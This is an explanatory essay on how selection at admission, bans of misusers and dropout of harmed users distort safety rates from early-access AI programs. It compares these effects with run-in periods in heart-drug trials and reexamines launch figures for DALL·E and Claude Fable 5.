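# How admission and removal rules in early-access AI programs distort safety evidence

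## How early-access programs produce safety numbers, and three ways they mislead

An early-access program releases an AI system to a limited set of users before, or instead of, general release. Each program has an admission rule that decides who gets in, such as vetting, an invitation, a score, a waitlist or a payment. Programs normally also have a removal rule, under which the developer bans, suspends or blocks people after misuse. While the program runs, the developer watches what users do and counts what goes wrong. Those counts can become safety evidence, such as the number of violations per 1,000 sessions or the share of users who report a bad experience. They describe the people who got in and stayed, so a wider public may get quite different results from the same system.

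An early case was GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, while it studied possible harms with outside partners. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that release and that of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only as a hosted service and whose weights leaked 12 days later. Developers now mostly stage releases by user rather than by model size. In June 2026, O'Brien reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that the new GPT-5.6 Sol would go only to a "small group of trusted partners" whom the US administration had approved. Google held back its Gemini 4 Argon from the public that September, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anthropic offers one underlying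 model in two forms, according to its product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Vetted organizations in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for Mythos 5.2, and everyone else gets Fable 5.2, which has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas.

Developers limit early access partly out of caution. A small, selected group gives the developer time to find problems. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds that any flaw does less harm and that the developer can update or shut down a hosted system with little disruption. OpenAI gave a similar reason for Sol, which it judged to be below its own risk threshold. It said Sol might still carry unforeseen risks in combination with other tools.

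The other reason for early access is to gather evidence. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) recommends "staged-release impact testing", in which a developer collects observational data on how people are likely to use, misuse and modify a model before opening it to all. Similarly, the safety measures suggested in the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) include giving access to vetted users, then expanding it gradually "based on post-market monitoring". The European Commission notes that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. What early users do can therefore decide whether later users get access, and the interval may be short. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after restricting such a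 model to a handful of organizations.

### From events to a rate

A safety rate is a count of events, such as forbidden outputs, complaints or accounts showing signs of distress, divided by a count of users, sessions or outputs. The choice of denominator can change the rate substantially. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in around 0.07% of users active in a given week but in 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference within the same traffic. These figures count signs of illness in users, not bad replies by ChatGPT. The document also reports that a new version of GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's standards in 92% of a set of hard mental-health conversations, against 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty and warned that error rates on them do not represent average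 traffic.

Two statistical terms help distinguish these numbers. The target population is the people a safety claim is about, such as everyone who will use the system after general release. The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including whom it covers, over what period, and how it handles people who leave or whom the developer removes. One example is "violations per 1,000 sessions in the first three months after general release, among everyone who signs up, counting banned users' sessions up to the day of the ban." The statement "Our violation rate is 1.1 per 1,000" doesn't specify an estimand because it leaves out these details.

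Some researchers specify the population their safety numbers describe. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study of ChatGPT traffic, mostly uses conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement. It excludes temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers and API traffic, and states that its misbehavior rates best represent "this filtered slice of production traffic". Such a statement is easy to write, and without it readers will tend to assume that the rates apply to everyone.

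### Selection at admission

Selection at admission occurs when the people admitted differ from the target population in ways that affect the violation rate. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 people apply to a program and each would use the system for 100 sessions a month. A violation here is a session in which the user gets the system to produce something the rules forbid. Of the applicants, 9,900 are ordinary users who commit 1 violation per 1,000 sessions, and the other 100 are misusers who commit 100 per 1,000.

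If the developer admits everyone, there are a million sessions a month. Ordinary users commit 990 violations, and misusers, who are 1% of users, commit 1,000, slightly more than half of the 1,990 total. The overall rate is 1.99 violations per 1,000 sessions.

If the program instead rejects 90 of the 100 misusers and no one else, it turns away 0.9% of applicants. The remaining 9,910 people commit 1,090 violations in 991,000 sessions, so the rate drops to 1.10 per 1,000 sessions, even though neither the system nor anyone's conduct has changed. If the developer then admits everyone and expects a rate of 1.10, it will see 1.99, about 81% more.

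The drop occurs because misuse is both concentrated in a few people and committed by people the gate can identify. The program's small size is not the cause, since a gate that rejected nine in ten applicants by lottery would still give 1.99 on average, with more noise. If every applicant had committed violations at the same rate, rejecting any 90 of them would not have changed the figure.

A gate can also hide a system that is getting worse. Suppose a new version raises the violation rate for ordinary users by half, to 1.5 per 1,000 sessions, and reaches the public-facing team just as the gate is introduced. The measured rate then falls from 1.99 to 1.60, which looks like an improvement. With open access, it would have risen to about 2.5.

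Admission rules can affect how vulnerable a program's users are, as well as how likely they are to misuse the model. *Safe for Whom* (2025) found a consistent safety gap for highly vulnerable users across models, subject areas and ways of telling the model about one's circumstances. A program that mostly admits professionals from large organizations probably has few such users. Its rate of harmful advice could be low for that reason alone, even if monitoring were perfect and nobody misused the model.

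### Removal of misusers

Removal happens after admission, and it differs from the gate because the violation being counted also ends the person's participation. Someone who commits many violations gets caught, and their later sessions never enter the data. Statisticians call this informative censoring, which means that the loss is related to the outcome, so the people still observed differ from those lost.

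If the developer admits the same 10,000 people with no gate and bans half of the remaining misusers at the end of each month, the rate falls from 1.99 in the first month to 1.50 in the second and 1.25 in the third.

| Program | Ordinary users | Misusers | Violations in the month | Per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all, first month | 9,900 | 100 | 1,990 | 1.99 |
| Gate rejects 90 misusers | 9,900 | 10 | 1,090 | 1.10 |
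| No gate, bans, second month | 9,900 | 50 | 1,490 | 1.50 |
| No gate, bans, third month | 9,900 | 25 | 1,240 | 1.25 |

The monthly rate fell because of who left the program, though on a chart it would look as if the system were improving or the safety team were fixing it. The quickest check is to look up the first-month rate of the 9,925 people still present in the third month. It was 1.25, the same as their third-month rate, and neither they nor the system changed in between.

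The ban example also shows why a developer must decide what quantity it wants to estimate before choosing a number to report. It could report the first month (1.99), the latest month (1.25) or all three months pooled (1.58), and each figure would be accurate but measure something different. The latest month's figure is the furthest from what a new group of users would produce, yet it is the most tempting to report because it is the most recent and the lowest.

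### Attrition of dissatisfied or harmed users

Attrition is the loss of participants who choose to leave or stop taking part. It matters most for harms that the developer cannot see in its logs and has to ask participants about, such as bad advice that someone followed or distress after a long conversation.

Suppose 1,000 people use a system and 200 of them have a bad experience. Half of those 200 leave before the developer sends a survey, as do 10% of the other 800. The survey reaches the remaining 820 people, of whom 100 had a bad experience, so the developer puts the share at 12.2% when it is really 20%.

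In general, if a share p of users had a bad experience, a share a of those left, and a share b of everyone else left, the survey finds

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

When a and b are equal, the formula gives p no matter how many people have left. A high response rate, which researchers usually cite as reassurance, is therefore weak evidence that a survey's result is accurate. In this example 82% of users answered, a rate most survey researchers would be glad to have, but the survey still missed half of the people it was meant to find. The error depends on the difference between a and b, which the developer cannot determine without learning something about the people who left.

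### When the error runs the other way

All of the examples so far make the system look safer than it would be in general use. This is more likely than the reverse when a developer screens users for trustworthiness and bans them for misuse, but the same arithmetic can also make a system look less safe.

Some programs admit people because they are good at finding failures. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invites safety and security researchers to apply for access to its upcoming models. If a program had 900 ordinary users and 100 testers who provoked violations as often as the misusers do, it would report 10.9 per 1,000, more than five times the open rate. Vetted security teams may also raise the rate, though by less, because their job is to look for exploitable flaws and an automatic monitor could easily mistake that work for an attack.

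Volunteers' reports can be skewed in the same way, presumably because people remember strange answers better than dull correct ones. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a system that communities use to collect their own evaluations of language models, participants submitted interactions that they "found worth reflecting on". As the paper acknowledges, the resulting failure rate applies to salient interactions, so it cannot be used as an estimate for all interactions.

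Attrition can make a program look worse than it is if satisfied users leave first. If half of the 800 satisfied users had finished their task and left, along with only 10% of the 200 others, the survey would have found that 31% were not satisfied, instead of 20%. A badly designed removal rule can have the same effect. A filter that removed 1,000 ordinary users by mistake and missed every misuser would raise the invented program's rate from 1.99 to 2.10. Working out the direction of the error requires knowing the particular rules, not just a general suspicion that developers' figures are too rosy.

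### A true fall in harm and a false inference

The gate and the bans can prevent harm as well as improve the figures. In the invented program, the gate prevents 900 violations a month, and by the third month the bans prevent 750. This reduces actual harm if the rejected misusers do not do the same damage with another product or a new account. The claim "Violations in our program fell from 1,990 to 1,090" is true, and the developer deserves credit for the drop.

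The model has not become safer, though the same figures seem to show that it has. An ordinary user and a misuser each get from it exactly what they got before. Open release would produce 1.99 violations per 1,000 sessions, not the rate of about 1.10 that the figures seem to support.

If the developer keeps banning misusers after general release, the relevant rate is the one under open access with enforcement. The figure of 1.25 does not estimate that rate either, because it comes from a group that has already been through two rounds of bans. If general release brings in 10,000 new people with the same mix, their rate in the first month will be 1.99 again, and the overall rate will depend on how fast new misusers arrive compared with how fast the developer catches them.

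Attrition has much less benefit, because a user who quits after being harmed has already been harmed. Leaving may spare that person further harm, but the drop from 20% to 12.2% in the survey does not reflect an improvement for anyone.

Comparisons between products need the same care. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share an underlying model but differ in both their users and their safeguards. If one had a lower rate of misuse, an outsider could not tell from that difference alone how much was due to the vetting and how much to the safeguards. Medical researchers have methods for separating such effects, including intention-to-treat analysis (which keeps everyone in the group they were first assigned to), weighting and bounds, but these methods need records of who was rejected, who left and who was removed.

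### What evaluation researchers have said about staged release

Researchers who study AI evaluation have known for some years that a staged release gives partial evidence, though they tend to discuss this only briefly. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) treat staged releases and pilot studies as a way to learn about a system's effects on institutions and society, with two main weaknesses. Findings from a pilot may not carry over to new contexts, especially when the study is very local. Small experiments can also mislead, because an effect that appears among a few users may vanish once everyone has the system. For example, a tool that writes better job applications helps the first hundred applicants who have it, but may help no one once every applicant does. They also note that a pilot realistic enough to be informative has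 to put the system into real use, with the risks that this brings. They write that safety "depends on who uses an AI system, with what goal in mind", which is a general form of the admission problem.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) conceded that staged release may not reveal all the uses of a model, and proposed that a neutral third party, a "staged release board", should choose who gets early access. This proposal also addresses the concern that auditors who get their access from the developer may believe they will lose it if they publish unflattering outputs. Any events they withhold would be missing from the numerator of a safety rate, which would bias the rate.

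Restricted access also makes published rates hard to check. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) argues that when only a few organizations can run a model, outsiders cannot easily evaluate its precision or false-positive rates, or see which kinds of software projects benefit. The paper prefers broader access for verified defenders, which would at least let different organizations report on the same things, but it does not claim that this would automatically solve the problem.

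The European code requires some of the right information. Signatories must document their assumptions about how people would use the model, and state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting its risks would no longer hold. Opening a restricted program to the public is such a condition. The code's eleven examples of monitoring methods include user feedback and collecting information on rule breaches, but not following up with people who have left a program, which would be easy to add.

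Of these ideas, a neutral board seems the most useful for admitting a wider range of ordinary users, including people who speak other languages, work in other trades, or have no reason to please the developer. It would add little evidence about misuse, because no responsible board would knowingly admit people who intend harm. In the invented program, screening missed ten misusers, and their sessions are the only evidence in its data that such users behave a hundred times worse than the rest. If screening had caught all 100 misusers, the program would have reported a rate of 1.00 and collected no data on them.

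## Heart-drug trials that dropped patients before randomization

Cardiologists ran into the admission problem decades before AI developers did, and their version is easier to study because some of them recorded how many patients they lost and why. The problem arose in trials with a run-in period, a phase before randomization when all eligible patients take the same thing, either the drug or a placebo, for a few weeks. Investigators drop those who react badly, get worse or skip their pills. They then randomly assign the rest to the drug or the comparison treatment and start the official count of outcomes.

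The practice is fairly common. *Prerandomization run-in periods in randomized controlled trials of chronic diseases*, by Collister, Rodrigues and colleagues, found run-in periods in 48 of 262 trial reports published in four leading medical journals between 2011 and 2016.

### A fair comparison with a low side-effect rate

Suppose 1,000 patients start a drug. Of these, 100 cannot tolerate it and stop within weeks, while each of the other 900 has a 5% chance of stopping later. In all, 145 people stop, or 14.5%. If investigators use a run-in, the 100 drop out before randomization. The investigators then randomize the other 900 and report that 5% of the drug group stopped.

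The comparison between the two groups is still fair. The 900 were split at random, so on average the groups match in age, illness, tolerance for the drug and everything else, measured or not. If fewer people die in the drug group, the drug is the likely reason. But a doctor writing a first prescription is treating someone like the original 1,000, and usually can't know whether this patient would have been among the 100 dropped before randomization.

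Early-access programs rarely randomize participants, so they usually have no comparison group. They publish a rate, which is the kind of result that a run-in distorts. Tesla screened people in a similar way when it used a driving score to admit testers of its driving software.

Two large heart-failure studies dropped patients before randomization. Packer and colleagues (1996), in *The effect of carvedilol on morbidity and mortality*, tested carvedilol, a beta-blocker that can make heart failure worse in the first weeks of treatment. McMurray, Packer and colleagues (2014), in *Angiotensin–Neprilysin Inhibition versus Enalapril in Heart Failure*, reported PARADIGM-HF, which compared a new drug, sacubitril/valsartan, with the standard drug, enalapril. PARADIGM-HF had two run-in periods before randomization, about two weeks on enalapril and then four to six weeks on the new drug. An "adverse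 event" here is a medical problem during treatment, whether or not the drug caused it.

| | Carvedilol run-in | PARADIGM-HF, enalapril run-in | PARADIGM-HF, new-drug run-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered | 1,197 | 10,513 | 9,419 |
| Left after a nonfatal adverse event or abnormal test | 60 | 657 | 605 |
| Died | 7 | 49 | 47 |
| Left for other reasons | 36 | 396 | 325 |
| Total lost | 103 | 1,102 | 977 |
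| Continued | 1,094 | 9,411 | 8,442 |

The 9,419 people who started the second run-in of PARADIGM-HF include eight who skipped the enalapril phase. The "other reasons" include withdrawn consent, protocol violations and administrative problems.

After randomization, 22 of 696 patients on carvedilol died (3.2%), against 31 of 398 on placebo (7.8%). Neither figure includes the seven run-in deaths. Adding all seven to the carvedilol group gives 29 deaths among 703 people, or 4.1%, still well below the placebo rate. Packer and colleagues noted that the benefit held when these deaths were included.

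The sum is rough. Everyone took carvedilol in the run-in, but only about 64% of them would have gone on to the carvedilol group, so counting all seven deaths against that group overstates its death rate. Some of the seven might have died without the drug, but the run-in had no comparison group, so nobody can say how many. The sum also omits any later deaths among the 96 people who left the run-in alive, which could make the death rate too low. About 61 of them would have gone to the carvedilol group, and roughly half of those would have had to die during the trial to raise its death rate to 7.8%. That seems very unlikely, so the survival benefit appears to hold.

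The side-effect figures are much less reliable. In *Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials* (1998), Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea reexamined the carvedilol results. After randomization, adverse reactions led 5.7% of the carvedilol group and 7.8% of the placebo group to stop treatment, so the drug appeared easier to tolerate than the placebo. If the 60 nonfatal events in the run-in are counted against carvedilol, the order reverses, with 5.1 events per 1,000 patient-weeks on the drug and 2.8 on placebo. They acknowledge that this is the reading least favorable to carvedilol, because some of those 60 people would have got worse anyway.

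Corrections for these exclusions can also be too large. In a smaller carvedilol trial in Australia and New Zealand, the investigators started 442 patients on the drug and dropped 27 who could not tolerate it. Of the 207 later randomized to carvedilol, 30 (14.5%) withdrew because of adverse effects. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues add the 27 to the 30 and get 57 of 234, or 24.4%. That figure is too high because the 27 came from all 442 people who started, not just those who would have been assigned to carvedilol. For someone starting the drug, the chance of stopping was about 20% (27/442 plus 14.5% of the remaining 94%).

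PARADIGM-HF lost a larger share of its patients. Of 10,521 people who entered, 2,079 (about 20%) never reached randomization, including 96 who died. The investigators later excluded 43 more because of invalid randomization or serious violations at their clinics. Over a median of 27 months, 21.8% of the new-drug group and 26.5% of the enalapril group died of cardiovascular causes or were hospitalized for heart failure. The groups were nearly equal in size, and 711 people died of any cause in the new-drug group, compared with 835 in the enalapril group. Counting all 96 run-in deaths against the new drug would be unfair, because 49 of those people died while taking enalapril, but even then the new drug's total would be 807, still below 835.

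Again, the tolerability figures are less reliable. During the new-drug run-in, 5.8% of patients left because of an adverse event in a median of 29 days. That is more than half the 10.7% of the new-drug group who stopped for the same reason over 27 months after randomization. Combining the two phases gives someone starting the drug a risk of about 15% of stopping because of an adverse event. This figure is approximate, partly because doctors could lower the dose after randomization but not during the run-in, and partly because these patients had already tolerated enalapril.

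McMurray and colleagues defended their design, noting that only 12% of patients failed to complete the run-ins because of adverse events, and that enalapril caused more trouble than the new drug after adjusting for time on each. They concluded that the results apply to a broad range of patients. That range includes people "likely to be able to take such an agent" without unacceptable side effects, which is hard for a doctor to judge beforehand. A critical commentary, *Paradigm-HF*, warned doctors to expect more intolerance in practice than the trial reported. Sicker patients seem to tolerate the drug less well. The American College of Cardiology's *Tolerability of Sacubitril/Valsartan in Advanced Heart Failure* (2022) describes a study in which about one in six patients developed intolerable side effects during a short run-in on the lowest starting dose.

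### People who take their pills

Some run-ins select patients for compliance rather than tolerance. Skipping a pill isn't an injury, but compliance is closely tied to health, so this selection can also distort the safety evidence.

The evidence comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a US trial that enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. One of its drugs was clofibrate, which lowers blood fats. In 1980 the investigators compared men who had taken at least 80% of their pills with men who had taken fewer. The James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the share of each group that died within five years.

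| Group | Took at least 80% of pills | Took fewer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

The placebo row shows that men who took their dummy pills faithfully did just as well as men who took clofibrate faithfully, so the low death rate among faithful clofibrate takers is not evidence that the drug saved their lives. Adjusting for 40 characteristics measured at the start made little difference. A later aspirin trial found the same pattern, with 5.1% of good compliers on placebo dying, compared with 22.0% of poor compliers.

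Several explanations are plausible. Men who take their pills may also look after themselves in other ways, and serious illness may cause some men to stop taking their pills. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which people who took their placebo had better outcomes even for road and workplace accidents.

If the project had kept only its compliant placebo patients, it would have reported a death rate of 15.1% instead of 19.4%, even though the placebo did not cause the difference. An AI program that keeps only the users who finish the training, follow the guidelines and answer every check-in could report a lower rate of harm in the same way.

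An initial compliance test doesn't remove the problem either. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, point out that the project had its own two-month placebo run-in, and only men who took at least 80% of their pills could continue. About a third of the randomized men later fell below that level, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*. The large gap in deaths between these men and the rest therefore appeared among men who had all passed a compliance test.

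Correcting for compliance is more feasible than researchers believed for decades, when they took the 1980 result as proof that it was impossible. In 2016 Murray and Hernán reanalyzed the placebo group with inverse probability weighting, which gives each remaining person more weight the less likely similar people were to remain. They also used health measurements taken after randomization, which the 1980 adjustment had not. The gap in deaths fell from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5 (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 7.0). Their 2018 estimates, which used a better model of when men died, ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 points, but their intervals were so wide that they add little precision.

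The correction depended on unusually detailed records. The investigators had 39 measurements of each man at the start and repeated most of them at visits every four months. A developer that knows only an account's email address and session count could not make a similar correction.

### Objections and defenses

Pablos-Méndez and colleagues accept that a trial with a run-in gives a valid comparison, but they object that doctors can't tell which patients the result applies to. If a trial enrolls only men under 65, a doctor can easily see whether a patient fits that description, but can't check whether the patient would have passed a run-in. Studies show that doctors are poor at predicting which patients will take their pills.

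They work through the Physicians' Health Study, which tested aspirin in male US doctors and dropped 33% of them after an 18-week run-in. Aspirin cut the risk of a heart attack to 0.56 of the placebo rate. A British trial without such a run-in found no significant effect (0.97). To estimate what the American trial would have found with everyone included, they assume that noncompliers would have got no benefit from aspirin. If R is the reported relative risk and q the share of people who passed the run-in, the revised relative risk is

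qR + (1 − q).

With q at 0.67, this gives 0.71. The number of people who must take aspirin for a year to prevent one heart attack is the reported number divided by q, so it rises from 541 to 807.

The formula also assumes that compliers and noncompliers would have the same risk without the drug, and the Coronary Drug Project gives good reason to doubt that. If noncompliers had 1.87 times the compliers' risk, which was the ratio for death among the project's placebo patients, the revised relative risk would be 0.77. The figure of 807 would not change, because people who get no benefit add no prevented heart attacks, whatever their risk. The ratio comes from heart-attack survivors, so it is a weak guide for healthy doctors, but the example shows that even a careful correction can be too small.

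A run-in on the active drug can also change what a trial measures. Everyone randomized is already taking the drug, so the placebo group consists of people who have just stopped. Comparing them with people who continue can overstate the benefit of starting the drug. Heart-failure patients who stopped digoxin had 5.9 times the risk of getting worse compared with those who kept taking it, but starting digoxin cut hospital admissions by only about a quarter and did not improve survival.

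The main argument for run-ins is that they increase statistical power, a trial's chance of detecting an effect that exists. If a third of patients don't take the drug and get no benefit, the average effect shrinks by a third, and a trial needs about 2.25 times as many randomized patients to detect it. With a run-in, the investigators start with 1.5 times as many people, drop the third who don't take the drug, and follow only the original number, which matters in a study that lasts years. Pablos-Méndez and colleagues reply that a precise estimate of the wrong quantity isn't efficient. They are right if the aim is to tell doctors what to expect, but less so if the aim is to learn whether a drug works at all.

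Run-ins can also protect patients by catching a bad reaction before someone commits to years of treatment. The protection is partial because everyone takes the drug during the run-in. The carvedilol run-in gave it to all 1,197 people, including the third or so who would otherwise have gone straight to placebo.

Sometimes a run-in makes a trial more useful. In the 1980s, many cardiologists gave heart-attack survivors a drug to suppress irregular beats and continued it if it worked. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial copied this routine, randomizing only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. More people died on the drugs than on placebo, and doctors could not object that the trial had tested the wrong patients. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that intends to screen users permanently can reasonably report the incident rate among those who pass the screening.

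### How much run-ins change the results

The most direct evidence suggests that run-ins exaggerate a drug's benefit slightly or not at all. *Effect of a Run‐In Period on Estimated Treatment Effects* (Murphy, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2022) compared 66 trials with run-ins to 111 without, all of drugs to prevent heart disease. Treatment cut the risk of cardiovascular events to 0.83 of the control rate in trials with run-ins and 0.88 in those without. In matched trials, the ratio of the with-run-in figure to the without-run-in figure was 0.95, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.01.

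Murphy and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often people stopped the drug because of adverse events, relative to the control group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the interval (0.85 to 1.29) leaves room for a sizable distortion in either direction. The analysis also pools run-ins on the drug with run-ins on placebo, and a placebo run-in can't remove anyone for reacting badly to the drug.

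Hulshof, Luijendijk and colleagues, in *Run‐in periods and clinical outcomes of antipsychotics in dementia*, found higher efficacy and a lower risk of side effects in trials with run-ins. They concluded that run-ins may have led researchers to underestimate side effects especially. This fits the carvedilol and PARADIGM-HF figures, where the benefit held up in every recount but the side-effect rate did not. Safety rates from early-access AI programs resemble side-effect rates much more than benefit figures, so they may be distorted in the same way.

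### Reporting everyone who entered

Pablos-Méndez and colleagues asked journals to consider requiring every abstract and methods section to state the type of run-in, the proportion of people excluded and the reasons for exclusion. PARADIGM-HF met most of this standard in its main text. Its flowchart lists the losses in each phase by reason, including deaths, which made the recounts above possible. The chart doesn't show what happened to the dropped patients afterwards. A full report would follow them to the end of the trial, since harm can appear after treatment stops, as researchers later found with the painkiller rofecoxib.

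An early-access program can follow the same rule without changing who gets in. The developer would publish how many people applied, how many it rejected, and how many left or lost their access, with reasons. It would also publish the violations and complaints recorded for each group up to the day its members left, and follow up with the people who left where possible.

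## Launch figures for DALL·E 2 and Claude Fable 5

In May 2022 OpenAI published a misuse rate from the early-access program for DALL·E 2, a system that makes images from written descriptions. It left out the counts of applicants, rejections and removals that readers need to interpret the rate. OpenAI had first opened the program to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, according to the timeline in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (OpenAI, 2022). *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported how the first users had behaved and announced that OpenAI would add up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist.

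They had made more than 3 million images. Of the images they downloaded or shared publicly, fewer than 0.05% drew a flag as possible violations of OpenAI's content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. Multiplying the two figures gives an upper limit on the rate of confirmed violations:

0.05% × 30% = 0.015%

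That is about 15 per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. If users had downloaded or shared all 3 million, there would have been fewer than about 450 confirmed violations. Jang doesn't say how many they downloaded or shared, so the real number may have been much smaller.

### What the DALL·E 2 rate leaves out

The denominator excludes images that people looked at and discarded, or copied with a screenshot. This might raise the rate, since people who set out to make a forbidden image would probably download it if they succeeded.

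It also excludes every request that OpenAI's text filters refused, because a refused request produces no image. This doesn't affect a count of the harmful images that got out, but it does affect an estimate of how often people try to misuse the system. The number of people trying was likely to change once OpenAI began admitting strangers from a waitlist.

One of the program's rules also affected the count. OpenAI had asked early users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. This probably kept some of the riskiest images out of the data, because fake photographs of real people were an obvious way to misuse DALL·E 2. Jang believed the request had reduced the potential for harm, and OpenAI planned to keep it for people joining from the waitlist. But it depended on cooperation, and 200 people OpenAI had picked as trustworthy had more reason to cooperate than later customers would.

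Violations that nobody flagged count as clean images in this rate, and the account deactivations probably lowered it further.

A rate per image is also a poor measure of how many people break the rules. Jang doesn't give the number of users or deactivated accounts. Suppose the program had 2,000 users who downloaded or shared a million images, and 100 of those users each had one confirmed violation. The rate per image would be 0.01%, which is within the published limit, but 5% of users would have broken the rules.

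By September 2022, when OpenAI dropped the waitlist, more than 1.5 million people were using DALL·E to make over 2 million images a day. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had strengthened its filters and built new ways to detect misuse, but it gave no updated violation rate. A new rate would have reflected both the better filters and the change in users. To separate these effects, OpenAI could have reported the September rate for the original 200 users next to the rate for everyone else.

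### The DALL·E 3 trial

The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports a different measure, taken from an "alpha" trial in which a small number of people used an early version of the model on ChatGPT and Discord. OpenAI analyzed more than 100,000 requests from the trial and found public figures in less than 2.6% of cases, or about 3,500 images.

The DALL·E 3 figure is more than 170 times the confirmed rate for DALL·E 2, but the two aren't comparable. The DALL·E 2 rate counts only images that users downloaded or shared and reviewers judged to be violations, while the DALL·E 3 figure counts a type of content, whether or not it broke a rule or was downloaded or shared.

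OpenAI also made better use of the DALL·E 3 result when it noticed that the system sometimes produced public figures whom the user had not named. It trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests, extended a list of blocked names and added a filter to remove generated images of public figures. For this purpose it hardly matters whether the alpha users resembled the public, because a fault that a few hundred people run into is real and the developer can fix it. The makeup of the group matters only for estimating how often the fault will occur elsewhere.

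The trial also seems to have exposed a weakness in OpenAI's testing. OpenAI was developing an automatic classifier to detect sexual images, and scored each version by how often it ranked an unacceptable image above an acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%. The first version scored 98.4% on images from red-teamers, who try to make a system misbehave, but only 63.7% on a set labeled "alpha", which presumably came from the trial. After OpenAI improved the training data, the scores rose to 98.8% and 85.1%.

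A team with only the red-team images would have concluded that the filter was nearly perfect from the start. At the settings OpenAI used, the first version caught 73.5% of the unacceptable images in the alpha set and the final version caught 93.9%. If OpenAI had used the first version to count such images, it would have missed about a quarter of them. The DALL·E 2 figure has the same weakness because it depends on how violations were flagged, and Jang doesn't estimate how many were missed.

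### Project Glasswing and the missing misuse rate

By 2026 developers worried more about cyberattacks than about fake photographs. In April, Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The model's *System Card* (2026) says that only "carefully vetted partners" would get access, for defensive work, through a program named Project Glasswing.

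Anthropic monitored the partners with automatic probes that sorted suspicious activity into three categories:

- prohibited use, such as developing a computer worm
- high-risk use that is sometimes legitimate, such as writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw
- use that is usually legitimate but could do harm, such as searching for vulnerabilities.

The probes didn't block anything, so that defenders could work freely.

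Anthropic therefore had a way to count possible misuse, but *Project Glasswing* (2026), its May 22 update, reports what the model found instead. Anthropic and about 50 partners had discovered more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. In a separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model flagged 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of the 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were of high or critical severity.

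These figures are well reported. They show how many findings the reviewers checked, who the reviewers were and how many findings held up. The update reports nothing similar on safety, neither a misuse rate nor a count of what the probes flagged.

A misuse rate from this group would have been hard to interpret anyway, and it would not have helped much in predicting what the public would do with the same model. Most flags would have come from the partners' normal work, and probably none of the partners, or almost none, were secretly attacking someone.

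Glasswing also gave Anthropic little evidence about how well its safeguards would work, because partners had none to get around. Anthropic could have checked how often a blocking system would have stopped a defender's legitimate work. But it could not have seen how people respond to being blocked, and some respond by looking for a workaround.

### "Early data" on Fable 5

In the May update, Anthropic said that neither it nor any other company had safeguards strong enough for a general release. On June 9 it judged that its safeguards were strong enough, and launched Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else, much the same split as in version 5.2. Fable 5 had extra classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier fired, an older and weaker model, Claude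 Opus 4.8, answered instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that according to its early data, "more than 95% of Fable sessions involve no fallback at all". Anthropic doesn't identify whose sessions these were. The announcement names several businesses that tried or tested the model before launch, including the payments company Stripe and the trading firm IMC, and Anthropic's own staff had also been using it. The early data might have come from any of these groups. Anthropic doesn't define a session or give the number of sessions or their dates.

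The missing information matters because the classifiers affected some users far more than others. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard fires in 90% of sessions about biology and 2% of other sessions. If 3% of sessions are about biology, as might be true of early users in software and finance, the overall rate is 4.6%. If members of the public ask about their symptoms and lab results often enough to raise that share to 10%, the overall rate is 10.8%. Anthropic's figure could therefore be accurate for its early users but less than half the rate the public would see.

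A low fallback rate was reassuring about how useful Fable 5 would be, but it didn't show how many people were trying to misuse the model or how many succeeded. The fallbacks included attempts at misuse, legitimate work that looked suspicious, and harmless questions. Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones.

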